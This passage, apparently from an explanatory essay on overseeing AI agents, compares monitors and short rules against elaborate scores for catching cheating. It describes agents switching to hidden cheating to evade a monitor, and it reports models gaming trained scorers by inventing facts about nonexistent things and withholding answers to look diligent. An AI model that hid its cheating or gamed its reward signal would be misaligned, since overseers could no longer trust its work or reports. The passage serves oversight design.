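Hochberg proposes the separate check. In the earlier invented example, suppose a second monitor also catches 90% of open cheating but 60% of hidden cheating. If 100 agents switch from open to hidden cheating, the first monitor's flags fall from 90 to 30, while the second's fall only to 60. If two thirds of the agents stop cheating instead, both monitors' flags fall to 30. The comparison works only if the second monitor is better at spotting hidden cheating and the firm knows each monitor's false alarm rate. It also stops working once the firm trains against the second monitor.

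### Is a short public rule easier to game than an elaborate score?

A simple review rule is probably easier for people to get around than a complex one. Phillips and colleagues count it as an advantage of fast-and-frugal trees that anyone can understand and use them, but this includes anyone who wants to get around them. Each question in a tree can also decide the outcome alone, so a developer who knows the firm's tree needs to change only one answer to avoid a flag at the last question. With a score that combines 50 cues, one change will often make too little difference, and the developer may not know which cue to change.

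Models can learn to exploit a score without being told how it works. Wang and colleagues trained models against elaborate scorers without explaining the scorers to them. One scorer favoured confident, specific answers, and the models trained with it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Another favoured displays of diligence, and the models trained with it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Between 41% and 66% of the models' gains on these scores reflected no real improvement.

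The same experiments give little support for simple rules. Models trained with a simple penalty for long answers did worse than models trained with no safeguard, and judges preferred them to the starting model only 60.4% of the time. But taking the lower of two elaborate scores did almost as badly, at 61.4%. Wang and colleagues did not directly compare a short triage rule with an elaborate one.

If an elaborate score uses text as input, an agent can also influence it by writing a persuasive explanation. A short rule based on system records does not use explanations. When people or models game a short rule, the firm can see which exit has changed and replace one question. With an elaborate score, it may notice only that the scores have drifted.

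Secrecy and complexity therefore protect a rule mainly against people. Against a model in training, the firm gains more by using cues the model can't easily fake and keeping the rule's flags out of the rewards. A short rule can meet both conditions. If the firm also has an elaborate score, it could keep that score out of training and selection and use it as the separate check.
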